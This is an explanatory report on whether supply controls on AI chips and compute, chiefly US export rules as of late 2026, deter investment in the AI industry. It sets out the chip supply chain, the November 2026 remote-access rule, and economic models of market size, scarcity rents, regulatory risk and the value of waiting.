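# Do supply controls on AI chips and compute deter the industry's development?

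## What supply controls on AI chips and compute are

A supply control is a government rule that limits how much of a good firms may make, who may receive it, or where it may be installed. In artificial intelligence (AI), the goods are the specialised processors that developers use to train and run their systems, and the data centres that house those processors. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and widened the restrictions in November 2026. Some authorities also limit the building of data centres. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to cap how many AI chips the world makes.

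The US government justifies its controls on national security grounds. People who want caps mostly fear that AI will advance faster than anyone can make it safe. Critics raise the same economic objection to both, arguing that a young industry needs investors and developers and that restricting its most important input will drive them away.

### Compute and the firms that supply it

Compute means the computing work available for training and running AI systems. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Training a model takes an enormous number of them because the developer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes far fewer per request, but the total grows with each request.

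Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of those multiplications at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed for graphics and games. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another. Chips are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the compute used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months and grown 350 million-fold in 13 years, while chip performance per dollar doubled only about every two years. Developers made up the difference by buying far more chips each year, so a limit on the number of chips would directly affect the industry's growth.

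Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's AI compute equalled about 20 million Nvidia H100s by May 2026. The H100 is a data-centre GPU that analysts use as a yardstick. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

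Supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. AMD competes with it, Broadcom helps large data-centre operators such as Google design their own, and Huawei and Cambricon design chips in China. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to order, which for advanced chips is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reported that TSMC took 72.5 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by South Korea's Samsung with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC with 5.4 per cent. Those shares cover all kinds of chips, including those in phones.

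An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked in layers and placed close to the processor. Three firms make nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gave estimated revenue shares of 50 per cent for SK hynix, 33 for Samsung and 18 for the American firm Micron (the sum exceeds 100 because of rounding). *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's annual report lists all three as suppliers, so even the dominant chip designer depends on them. A specialised packaging step then joins the memory to the processor. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

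Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration at each of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Who supplies it | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | ASML | 10,000 |
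| Advanced packaging | One firm does close to 90 per cent | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing platforms | Several large providers | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier AI models | About a dozen providers | About 1,150 |

The best-known AI companies sit at the most competitive end of the chain. Akimitsu adds that each input at the upstream end makes up only a small share of the cost of the product that contains it, so a higher price for the input barely changes the product's cost, but losing the input stops production.

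### Why hardware is easier to control than software

Training data, algorithms and finished models are hard for a government to control because anyone can copy them almost for free once they are published. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists four properties that make compute easier to control. It is detectable because large clusters use so much power; one with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. It is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Regulators can quantify it in operations per second or in chips delivered. And its supply chain depends on the few firms in the table.

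Concentrated supply is especially useful to a regulator, because a rule that binds ASML, TSMC and three memory makers reaches almost every advanced AI chip. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this concentration a governance asset and urges governments to preserve it, because officials can track new chips more easily and have fewer factories to watch when the chips come from few sources.

Hardware controls can be evaded. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*. Software can also weaken these controls. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on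 machines spread across continents, though nobody knows whether that method can keep pace with the largest models. China also makes its own chips, whose supply the United States cannot block by refusing an export licence. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, cite an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese firms such as Huawei was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027.

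### Four kinds of control

An export control requires a seller to get a licence before supplying a good, or access to it, to certain countries or buyers. Export controls on AI chips restrict who can get them, but the total number of chips may stay the same if other customers buy what the barred ones would have bought.

A production quota caps the total amount of a good that firms may make in a period, and buyers compete for what is made. The scarcity would raise chip prices, and the chip makers would most likely collect the increase.

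Governments can also control the last part of the supply chain, the buildings and electricity that chips need to run. An authority that refuses permits or grid connections for new data centres limits compute without restricting chip sales. People call a temporary refusal a pause or a moratorium.

A training compute threshold limits how compute is used without restricting the sale of chips. It sets a number of FLOP for training a single model, above which the developer must stop, ask permission, or take on extra duties. A hard limit could still affect chip makers indirectly, because a developer barred from training larger models has less reason to order more chips.

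### The rules in force in December 2026

No government caps the production of AI chips. Production limits exist only in proposals, some of them for a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, argues that inspectors could feasibly monitor the factories. Limits on data centres do exist, but they differ from place to place.

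Legal thresholds for training compute have so far triggered duties rather than bans. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The United States had a reporting rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

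That leaves export controls, and above all the American ones, as the supply controls with real force. They start from a measure of chip power that regulators call total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

$$TPP = 2 \times MAC \times b$$

*MAC* is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. Each operation consists of one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. *b* is the length in bits of the numbers the chip works with, and including it stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. If a chip handles several lengths, regulators take the highest result. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000.

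The strictest category covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, which includes small, dense chips that a buyer could combine. Related rules cover high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, including ASML's EUV machines.

According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 the US required a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, and to send them anywhere for a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company could not freely buy the chips, but it could apparently rent time on them in a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, released a rule that deals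 mainly with renting. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also rescinds a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the agency had never enforced.

The new rule requires a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (the total across all the chips involved) to companies from the embargoed group or Macau. At about 16,000 TPP per chip, that is about 750 H100s, a figure The Vanguard USA (2026) attributes to the news site TechCrunch. The embargoed group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites, because the total includes all data centres that share resources over a network, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule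 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

Given enough time, a customer with 750 H100s could train a substantial model, which suggests the 750-chip line isn't absurdly low, even though it is only about one part in 27,000 of the world's AI compute. At full theoretical speed, that many H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second and would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in around five months. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so they would take longer.

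Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Officials will decide applications case by case. Systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media are exempt.

The rule also requires a licence to ship the chips themselves to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that chips may be passed on to a barred buyer. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the shipments appear in monthly reports, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A further licence requirement, with its own exceptions, covers the United Arab Emirates.

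The controls do not stop all chip sales to China. Washington has allowed Nvidia to apply for licences to sell Chinese buyers its H200, a chip somewhat below the top of its range, on condition that the US government collects 25 per cent of the sales. Reuters reports that officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one Nvidia could export before the H200 decision, and 3.54 times afterwards. Anyone estimating how much the export controls have deterred investment therefore has to specify which year's controls they mean.

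### The objection, taken apart

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is sympathetic to regulation but fairly presents the objection that barriers to trade in compute could slow one of the most promising sectors of the economy, which has benefited greatly from low barriers to entry, competition and trade. This objection combines four claims that need different evidence.

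One is that total investment falls. Investors expect lower returns and put their money into something other than AI, so the world ends up with fewer chip factories, data centres and AI firms than it otherwise would have.

Investment can also move. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes what looks like an example. As the United States tightened its rules, demand for the most advanced chips plummeted in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing time back into China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. An economist with figures for only one country would have missed the move, recording a collapse in China or a boom in Malaysia.

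Uncertainty about future rules may also delay investment. Building a data centre is expensive and hard to reverse, so a company that expects new rules next year has a reason to wait for them. Companies faced this uncertainty after the US government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce its worldwide licensing scheme, because the replacement took eighteen months to come into force. A delay may not show up in a ten-year investment total, but it could still do harm because chips become outdated within a few years.

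The remaining claim is that the money stays but goes to different technology. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that controls give the target countries strong incentives to develop alternatives. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with earlier rules, and wrote software to work around the slower connections. Research in the target country may even rise, while the American firms that would have supplied it lose a customer.

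The answer also depends on whose investment is at stake, because a single control can hurt one group while helping another. An export control on Nvidia reduces its Chinese sales. But the ANI report describes TSMC's most advanced production lines as fully booked in mid-2026, so Nvidia can probably sell to American buyers the chips it cannot sell to China. Its loss may therefore be small, and American buyers may wait less. In China, AI developers pay more for worse chips, while Huawei and SMIC gain customers who can no longer choose Nvidia. Controls can also hurt countries they do not target. Under the November rule, chip designers from outside a list of trusted places cannot gain "authorized" status. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those in Israel unless they already hold a separate approval.

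A production quota would distribute the costs differently. Buyers everywhere would pay more, and chip makers might sell fewer chips but earn more on each one.

### Two ways to measure the effect

Much of the evidence on these claims rests on two statistical methods, and both have weaknesses that matter for chips.

Economists use event studies to estimate how investors reacted to a piece of news. They use a firm's share price over a quiet period, often several months, to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. Then, for the days around the news, they calculate the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the one the usual pattern predicts. The formula is $AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$, where $R_m$ is the market's return and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the firm's usual pattern. For a company worth $4.5 trillion, as Nvidia was in early 2026, an abnormal return of minus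 2 per cent means that shareholders think the news cost them $90 billion. The method works only if the news was a surprise and nothing else happened at the same time. The November 2026 rule meets neither condition well. BIS (2026) dated its announcement 15 November, a Sunday, but the rule took effect only on the 19th, and lawyers had expected parts of it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had resigned amid a scandal only days earlier. An event study also measures expected profits rather than investment, and the two can diverge. Under a quota, for example, a chip maker's shares could rise while its output fell.

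Difference-in-differences compares two groups before and after a rule that affects only one of them. If investment falls from 100 to 80 in a regulated country and rises from 100 to 110 in a similar, unregulated one, the comparison suggests that the regulated country would have gained 10 without the rule. It lost 20 instead, so the estimated effect is minus 30. This estimate assumes that investment in the two countries would have moved in parallel without the rule, which economists usually check by seeing whether it did so in earlier years. With chips, the rule may also change investment in the comparison country. If 20 units of investment move from the regulated country to its neighbour, investment falls to 80 in the first and rises to 120 in the second. The estimated effect is then minus 40, though the two countries' total investment has not changed. A study that used Malaysia as the comparison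 for China would make this mistake.

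## How a supply control changes the return on an investment

Investors compare what a project costs with what they expect it to earn. A supply control can shrink the project's market, raise the price of what it sells, make investors fear a harsher rule later, or give them a reason to wait until they know what the rule will be. Predicting the effect of the next rule requires knowing why earlier rules changed investment, which an estimate of the size of the change does not explain. Economists have a small model for each of these effects, and invented numbers are enough to show how they work.

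### A smaller market pays for less research

Designing a chip costs the same whether the firm sells a thousand or a million, so a firm that expects to sell more can justify spending more on research. Economists call this the market-size effect.

Suppose a firm that spends x on research develops 2√x new products, and each product earns M, the size of the market. The firm gets back 2M√x. The square root means that each extra unit of spending produces less than the one before, because the firm tries its best ideas first. The firm gains by spending more until the last unit of research brings in exactly one unit of revenue:

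$$\max_x \; 2M\sqrt{x} - x \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{M}{\sqrt{x}} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = M^2$$

With M at 10, the firm spends 100, develops 20 products and earns 200. If an export control closes off a fifth of the market, M drops to 8. The firm now spends 64, develops 16 products and earns 128. Its research spending has fallen by 36 per cent, but the number of products it develops has fallen by only 20 per cent.

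The 36 per cent depends heavily on the square root. A more general version replaces 2√x with xᵃ/a, where a lies between 0 and 1 and a higher a means that returns diminish more slowly. The best spending is then M raised to the power 1/(1−a), and a market 20 per cent smaller has these effects:

| Value of a | Research spending | New products |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −24% | −5% |
| 0.5 (the square root) | −36% | −20% |
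| 0.8 | −67% | −59% |

Research on medicines has produced estimates near both ends of this table. Because good drugs can create large markets, Acemoglu and Linn (2003), in *Market Size in Innovation*, isolated the effect of market size on new drugs by using changes in the age of the US population, which alter the number of likely patients for a type of drug regardless of how good the drugs are. They found that a market 1 per cent larger brought 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs, which is at or beyond the bottom row. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found that the same increase brought only about 0.25 per cent more, which matches the top row.

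Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Acemoglu and Linn's figure includes generics, which are copies of existing drugs and responded more strongly than original ones, while Dubois and colleagues counted only new chemical entities. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Acemoglu and Linn (2004) also reported a large effect on original drugs. Market size may have a weaker effect on basic science. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins found no causal link between market size and biomedical research in the decade after Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began covering prescription drugs. All these estimates are for medicines, so I would not use them to make a forecast for Nvidia.

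A smaller market can also stop research altogether. In Acemoglu and Linn's basic model, competition limits research spending, rather than diminishing returns. The firm with the best drug earns a yearly profit until someone invents a better one, and firms keep joining the race to replace it until a dollar of research brings only a dollar of expected profit. Total yearly research spending then equals the yearly profit minus r/s, where r is the interest rate and s is the yearly chance of success per unit of spending. With a profit of 10 and r/s at 2, the industry spends 8 a year. A market 20 per cent smaller cuts the profit to 8 and research to 6, a fall of a quarter. If success is harder, so that r/s is 9, the same loss of market cuts research from 1 to zero. Lost sales therefore cut research by the largest proportion in fields where it was barely worth doing.

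An export control also enlarges somebody's market. Suppose that an American firm with M at 10 loses 2 of it to a Chinese rival whose own M was 2. Under the square-root curve, the rival's research rises from 4 to 16 and the American firm's falls from 100 to 64. The rival has quadrupled its spending, but the two together spend 80 where they used to spend 104. (Whether the rival also directs its research at different technology is a separate question.)

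These effects occur only if the market actually shrinks. While a chip maker has more orders than it can fill, M does not change.

### A cap raises the price

To see what a production quota does to profits, suppose that buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q, and that each unit costs 20 to make, including a normal return on the factory. Without a quota, firms in a competitive industry keep expanding as long as the price exceeds the cost, so they sell 80 units at 20 each and make no extra profit. The total difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay, called buyers' surplus, is half of 80 × 80, or 3,200.

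| Cap | Price | Industry profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 90 | 700 | 50 | 750 |

The profit in the third column is a scarcity rent. Firms earn it because the cap prevents anyone from making more and pushing the price back down to 20. Even the severe cap of 10 leaves the industry with more profit than before, and buyers pay for all of that profit. For AI chips, the buyers are cloud companies and AI developers, so a quota could deter investment in AI models while making chip production more profitable.

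A supply cap can cause losses on factories that already exist. Suppose that 12 of the 20 each unit costs pays for the factory, and that firms have already built enough capacity for 80 units, at a cost of 960. Under a cap of 40, they still make a profit of 1,120. Under a cap of 10, they take in 900 and spend 80 on running costs, which leaves 820 to cover the 960, so they lose 140. Investors who remember that loss would be more hesitant to fund the next factory.

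A monopolist gains nothing from the cap because it already restricts its output to the most profitable level, which here is 40 units at a price of 60, for a profit of 1,600. A cap of 60 has no effect on it, and any cap below 40 lowers its profit, though a small cut lowers it only slightly. At an output of Q, its profit is 1,600 − (40 − Q)², so a cap of 30 reduces its output by a quarter but its profit by only about 6 per cent, and a cap of 20 halves its output and reduces its profit by a quarter.

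An industry of a few firms falls between the two extremes. If three equal firms each choose their own output, given what the others produce, they sell 60 units in total and earn a joint profit of 1,200. Each would like the others to cut back, but none will cut back alone. A cap of 40 units on their total output imposes the cut and raises their joint profit to 1,600.

#### Which case AI chips resemble

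At the design stage, AI chips look much more like the monopolist's case than the competitive one. Epoch AI estimates in *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* that the B200, a data-centre chip, earns a margin of about 80 per cent, which implies a price of around $32,000. Nvidia keeps most of its revenue even after paying for research and overheads. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion.

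Some of that profit may come from shortage rather than market power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that demand still exceeds supply. In that case, the limits of factories and memory suppliers already cap output. A legal quota above what the factories can make would change nothing. A quota below it would reduce Nvidia's profit more than the monopolist's arithmetic suggests, because the shortage already holds output below the level Nvidia would choose. If the factories can make only 30 units and a quota allows 25, a 17 per cent cut in output lowers profit by about 8 per cent, from 1,500 to 1,375.

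Competition has the opposite effect, since large data-centre operators design their own chips. Kress largely avoided an analyst's question about whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share against these chips. The more buyers can turn to them, the closer the industry comes to the three-firm case, in which a moderate cap on all firms raises profits. I think a moderate quota would reduce Nvidia's profits, though by a much smaller percentage than its output, and might well benefit its smaller competitors.

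The return also depends on which stage of the supply chain holds the quota rights. If governments gave the rights to chip designers, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory would compete for fewer orders and memory prices would probably fall. If the memory makers held the rights, they would collect the rent. Suppliers already seem to collect some of the rent from the present shortage. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs on existing orders, and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent in the following quarter.

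#### Who keeps the rent

In the competitive example with a cap of 60, the right to make one unit is worth 20, the gap between the price of 40 and the cost of 20. If the government gives the rights away, the firms keep the 1,200. If it auctions them, firms bid up to 20 for each and the government collects the 1,200. A tax of 20 per unit has the same result as the auction, because it raises the cost to 40, and buyers want only 60 units at that price. Buyers pay 40 in all three cases. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation*, also describe intermediate cases, such as handing out half the permits free, which is equivalent to a tax with half the revenue returned. They add that the United States gave power companies sulphur dioxide permits free because that won political support.

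Free rights can also discourage companies from moving to places with laxer rules, and Bornstein and Bedi (2026) explain in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that emissions schemes use them for this purpose. They describe two common ways to allocate the rights. Under grandfathering, each firm gets rights to a fraction of its past emissions. If a chip quota that cut output from 80 to 60 worked this way, every existing firm would get free rights to three-quarters of its old production, while a start-up would get none and have to buy them at 20 apiece. Under benchmarking, a firm's allowance depends on its current output and an efficiency standard, so a newcomer also qualifies. However, the total grows as firms expand, so a regulator who wants a fixed ceiling has to keep scaling the allowances down. Grandfathering is the more worrying method for young industries, which are the subject of the usual objection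 to supply controls.

A tax leaves a monopolist much worse off than a free quota does. A free quota of 30 leaves it with 1,500, only 100 less than before. A tax of 20 per unit also leads it to sell 30 units at 70, but the government takes 600 and the monopolist keeps 900. The 25 per cent that Washington collects on H200 sales to China resembles the tax, though it is a share of revenue rather than a fixed charge per unit.

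Auctioning import licences to buyers can fail to raise any money. Suppose a country allows in only 30 units from a foreign monopolist and auctions the licences. Buyers will pay 70 for each of the 30 units. If the monopolist kept its price at 60, a licence would be worth 10, so it raises the price to 70 and the licence is worth nothing. Krishna (1990) showed in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* that these auctions never raise revenue when the seller can charge each country a different price. When buyers can resell across borders, the auctions still raise none as long as the quota is not too far below the amount the country would import freely. In *Making Altruism Pay in Auction Quotas*, Krishna suggested giving the producer part of the auction revenue, so that it has less reason to raise its price and the auction raises revenue again.

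### The chance that a later rule ends the market

A project that earns 10 a year forever is worth 100 to an investor who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. Suppose that each year, after the profit comes in, there is a 10 per cent chance that a new rule closes the market for good. Let V be the project's value today. In a year the investor receives 10 and has a 90 per cent chance of still owning a project worth V, so V = (10 + 0.9V)/1.1, which gives V = 50. The risk of a rule halves the project's value before any rule takes effect.

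Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, give a general formula for this. If an investor discounts at a rate r and has a chance π of losing the investment each year, next year's value is multiplied by (1 − π)/(1 + r). This is much like raising the interest rate, in the example from 10 per cent to 20. (They assume the loss comes before the year's profit arrives, which would make the project worth 45.) They count unexpected export taxes and erratic court decisions as such losses, as well as outright seizure.

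The first few percentage points of risk reduce the project's value the most. A 1 per cent yearly chance cuts it from 100 to 91, and a 5 per cent chance cuts it to 67. But few export controls close a whole market. If the rule would reduce the project's yearly profit by only 30 per cent, the same 10 per cent chance lowers its value to 85.

The lifetime of the asset matters even more. A project that earns 10 a year for five years is worth about 38 without the risk and 32 with it, a loss of 16 per cent rather than half. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so an investor who buys them has little exposure to a rule that might come in 2035. The owner of a chip factory or a data centre's power connection is much more exposed. An exemption for existing facilities removes the risk for anyone who builds early, and can set off a rush to build before the rule takes effect.

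Risk in one country can move investment elsewhere without reducing the total by much. An investor will choose a site abroad worth 60, which earns only 6 a year but faces no such rule, over the risky site worth 50. If every country carries the same risk, as it would under a treaty, there is no safe site, and investors either leave the industry or require a higher return to invest at home.

The risk of losing an asset can also lead its owner to use it sooner. Bohn and Deacon found that countries with insecure ownership lost more forest, because people who might lose their trees cut them sooner. The same countries drilled for less oil and pumped it more slowly, because producing oil requires expensive equipment first. A new chip factory also requires expensive equipment, so this kind of risk should discourage building one. Finished chips in a warehouse are more like the trees, and a threatened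 export ban should lead their owner to ship them quickly.

### Waiting until the rule is known

In the last example the investor could only take the project or leave it, but often an investor can also wait a year. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and officials will settle a rule next year. The data centre will then be worth 160 if the rule is lenient and 60 if it is strict, with equal chances. Building now also earns 10 in the first year. The average of 160 and 60 is 110, which is worth 100 today at a 10 per cent discount rate. Adding the 10 and subtracting the cost leaves a gain of 10, so the usual advice would be to build.

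An investor who waits builds only if the rule turns out lenient. That gives a one-in-two chance of gaining 60 a year from now:

$$\frac{0.5 \times (160 - 100)}{1.1} \approx 27$$

Waiting is therefore worth 17 more than building now, even though it gives up a year of earnings, because it avoids the loss of 60. Building now gives up the option not to build, so the value of that option is part of the cost of building.

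*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a similar example, in which a factory is worth 300 to an investor who builds at once and 386 to one who waits a year. Waiting has this value only if the investor cannot get the money back, as with a steel plant that is useful only for making steel, and can still invest later. Data-centre chips only partly meet the first condition. Owners can resell them if their own business fails, but a strict rule that affects every buyer at once also lowers the resale price.

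The investor delays here because of uncertainty, and a strict rule need not cause any delay. If officials announced a rule today that made the data centre worth 105 for certain, the investor would build immediately, even though it was worth 110 on average before. Pindyck concludes that governments wanting more investment may attract more of it with stable and credible policy than with tax breaks or lower interest rates.

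Small uncertainties do not matter much. Keeping the average at 110, waiting pays only once the good outcome exceeds 122 and the bad one falls below 98. Waiting also has costs. First-year earnings of more than 27 would tip the decision towards building now, and so would a chance of more than about 63 per cent that a rival takes the market in the meantime. AI developers in a race may face both. That is probably the best reason to doubt that uncertainty about rules holds back data centres as much as it might hold back, say, a copper mine. (*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that the timing and size of Canadian copper-mine investments fitted the theory well.)

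Real projects change in value all the time, rather than once. For that case Pindyck sets out a model from McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*. The investor should build only when the project's value reaches a threshold V*, which is a multiple of its cost I:

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}\, I, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

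Here r is the interest rate, δ is the yearly return the investor gives up by waiting, and σ measures how much the project's value swings in a year. With r and δ at 4 per cent and σ at 20 per cent, β is 2, so the project must be worth twice its cost before the investor should build. McDonald and Siegel found the same factor of two under reasonable assumptions. Raising σ to 30 per cent increases the threshold to about 2.8 times the cost. Raising δ to 8 per cent, with σ at 20 per cent, lowers it to about 1.4 times. A fast-moving industry has high values of both σ and δ, which have opposite effects on the threshold, so the model alone cannot determine how long AI investors should wait.

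### When each effect deters investment, and how it would show up

| Effect | Deters investment when | Expected in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller market | The seller cannot replace the lost sales, and its research costs are large | Research falls at firms that lost sales and rises at firms that gained them |
| Scarcity rent | For chip makers, when one firm dominates or the state takes the rent; for chip buyers, whenever the cap binds | Prices and margins rise while output falls |
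| Risk of a later rule | The asset lasts long, the feared rule is severe and existing facilities get no exemption | Long-lived projects shrink most, for as long as the threat lasts |
| Value of waiting | The cost is hard to recover, the decision is near and delay is cheap | Investment dips before the decision and recovers after it |

Timing helps to distinguish waiting from risk. A fall in investment that ends when officials publish the final rule, even a fairly strict one, suggests that firms were waiting for it, while a fall that lasts for years without any new rule suggests that risk is the cause. Timing is less helpful for identifying the effect of market size, because firms can respond to a change they expect. Acemoglu and Linn found that drug entry responded most strongly to the current market and to the market five to ten years ahead, so research may start to fall well before an announced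 control takes effect.

Uncertainty, like a quota, can make share prices a poor guide to investment, because the right to invest later is worth more when the future is harder to predict. Pindyck gives the example of oil companies in the mid-1980s, which paid more than ever for drilling leases while spending less on developing them. An event study would have shown a gain for the owners of those leases.

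A control's effects on investment can also offset each other. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips closed part of the Chinese market to American suppliers, which should reduce investment. It also ended the wait for a replacement for the abandoned licensing scheme, which should lead companies to make some of the investments they had held back. Both effects could be large even if total investment barely changed.

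## Lost sales and chip makers' research spending

Critics of export controls often worry most about the country that imposes them. They argue that a chip maker that loses its Chinese customers earns less and therefore spends less on research, so the control weakens the industry that officials wanted to protect. Economists have good evidence that American firms lost revenue when Washington blacklisted their Chinese customers. There is much less evidence about the effect on research spending, and Nvidia's recent accounts show that a chip maker can lose most of the Chinese market and keep growing.

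### Suppliers that lost Chinese customers

The most careful work on lost revenue is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025). The researchers collected by hand the dates on which BIS added 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes to its lists of restricted buyers. The best known of these lists is the Entity List. An American firm needs a licence to supply anyone on it, and BIS usually refuses. The researchers then matched the names with a database of which companies supply which, and found 156 publicly traded American suppliers with usable share prices and 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when one of their customers was added to a list. Most of the suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery.

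The suppliers dropped the blacklisted customers, as the law required, but they also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not blacklisted than similar firms did. They may have feared that those customers would be blacklisted next, or would pass the goods on to a blacklisted firm. They also took on fewer new Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues report a fall of 60 to 68 per cent, but this looks like a mistake, because their coefficients (−0.47 and −0.52, on a logarithmic scale) imply a fall of about 40 per cent. Over the next three years the suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries.

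To measure the damage, the researchers compared each supplier with a blacklisted customer to firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no blacklisted customers. The comparison ran from three years before the blacklisting to three years after.

| Outcome | Change relative to similar firms |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average level |
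| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Term loans from banks | Down by nearly half |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Banks also charged the suppliers more and lent for shorter periods. This comparison probably overstates the damage slightly because of how Crosignani and colleagues selected suppliers. When BIS listed the same Chinese group several times, they kept a supplier only if the first listing was also the one that hurt its share price most, which excluded 17 of the 156. They report similar but noisier results without this filter.

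The table has no row for research spending because it was not measured, and the rows for capital spending, jobs and profit are poor substitutes. Capital spending covers buildings and machines, while accountants treat most research as a running cost. Some of the lost jobs may have been in research. But lower profit doesn't show that research spending fell, because a supplier that responded by spending more on research, to find products it could sell elsewhere, would also have reported a lower profit.

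These figures also average over listings since 2010 in many industries, so they don't measure the effect of the October 2022 chip rules. *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, presents them as if they did.

### What a 20-day price fall can show

The suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 per cent more than expected in the 20 trading days after a listing, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value. Multiplying by 156 suppliers gives about $130 billion, the study's most quoted number. The expected return came from a model that allows for movements in the whole market and for the usual differences in returns between large and small companies and between cheap and expensive shares.

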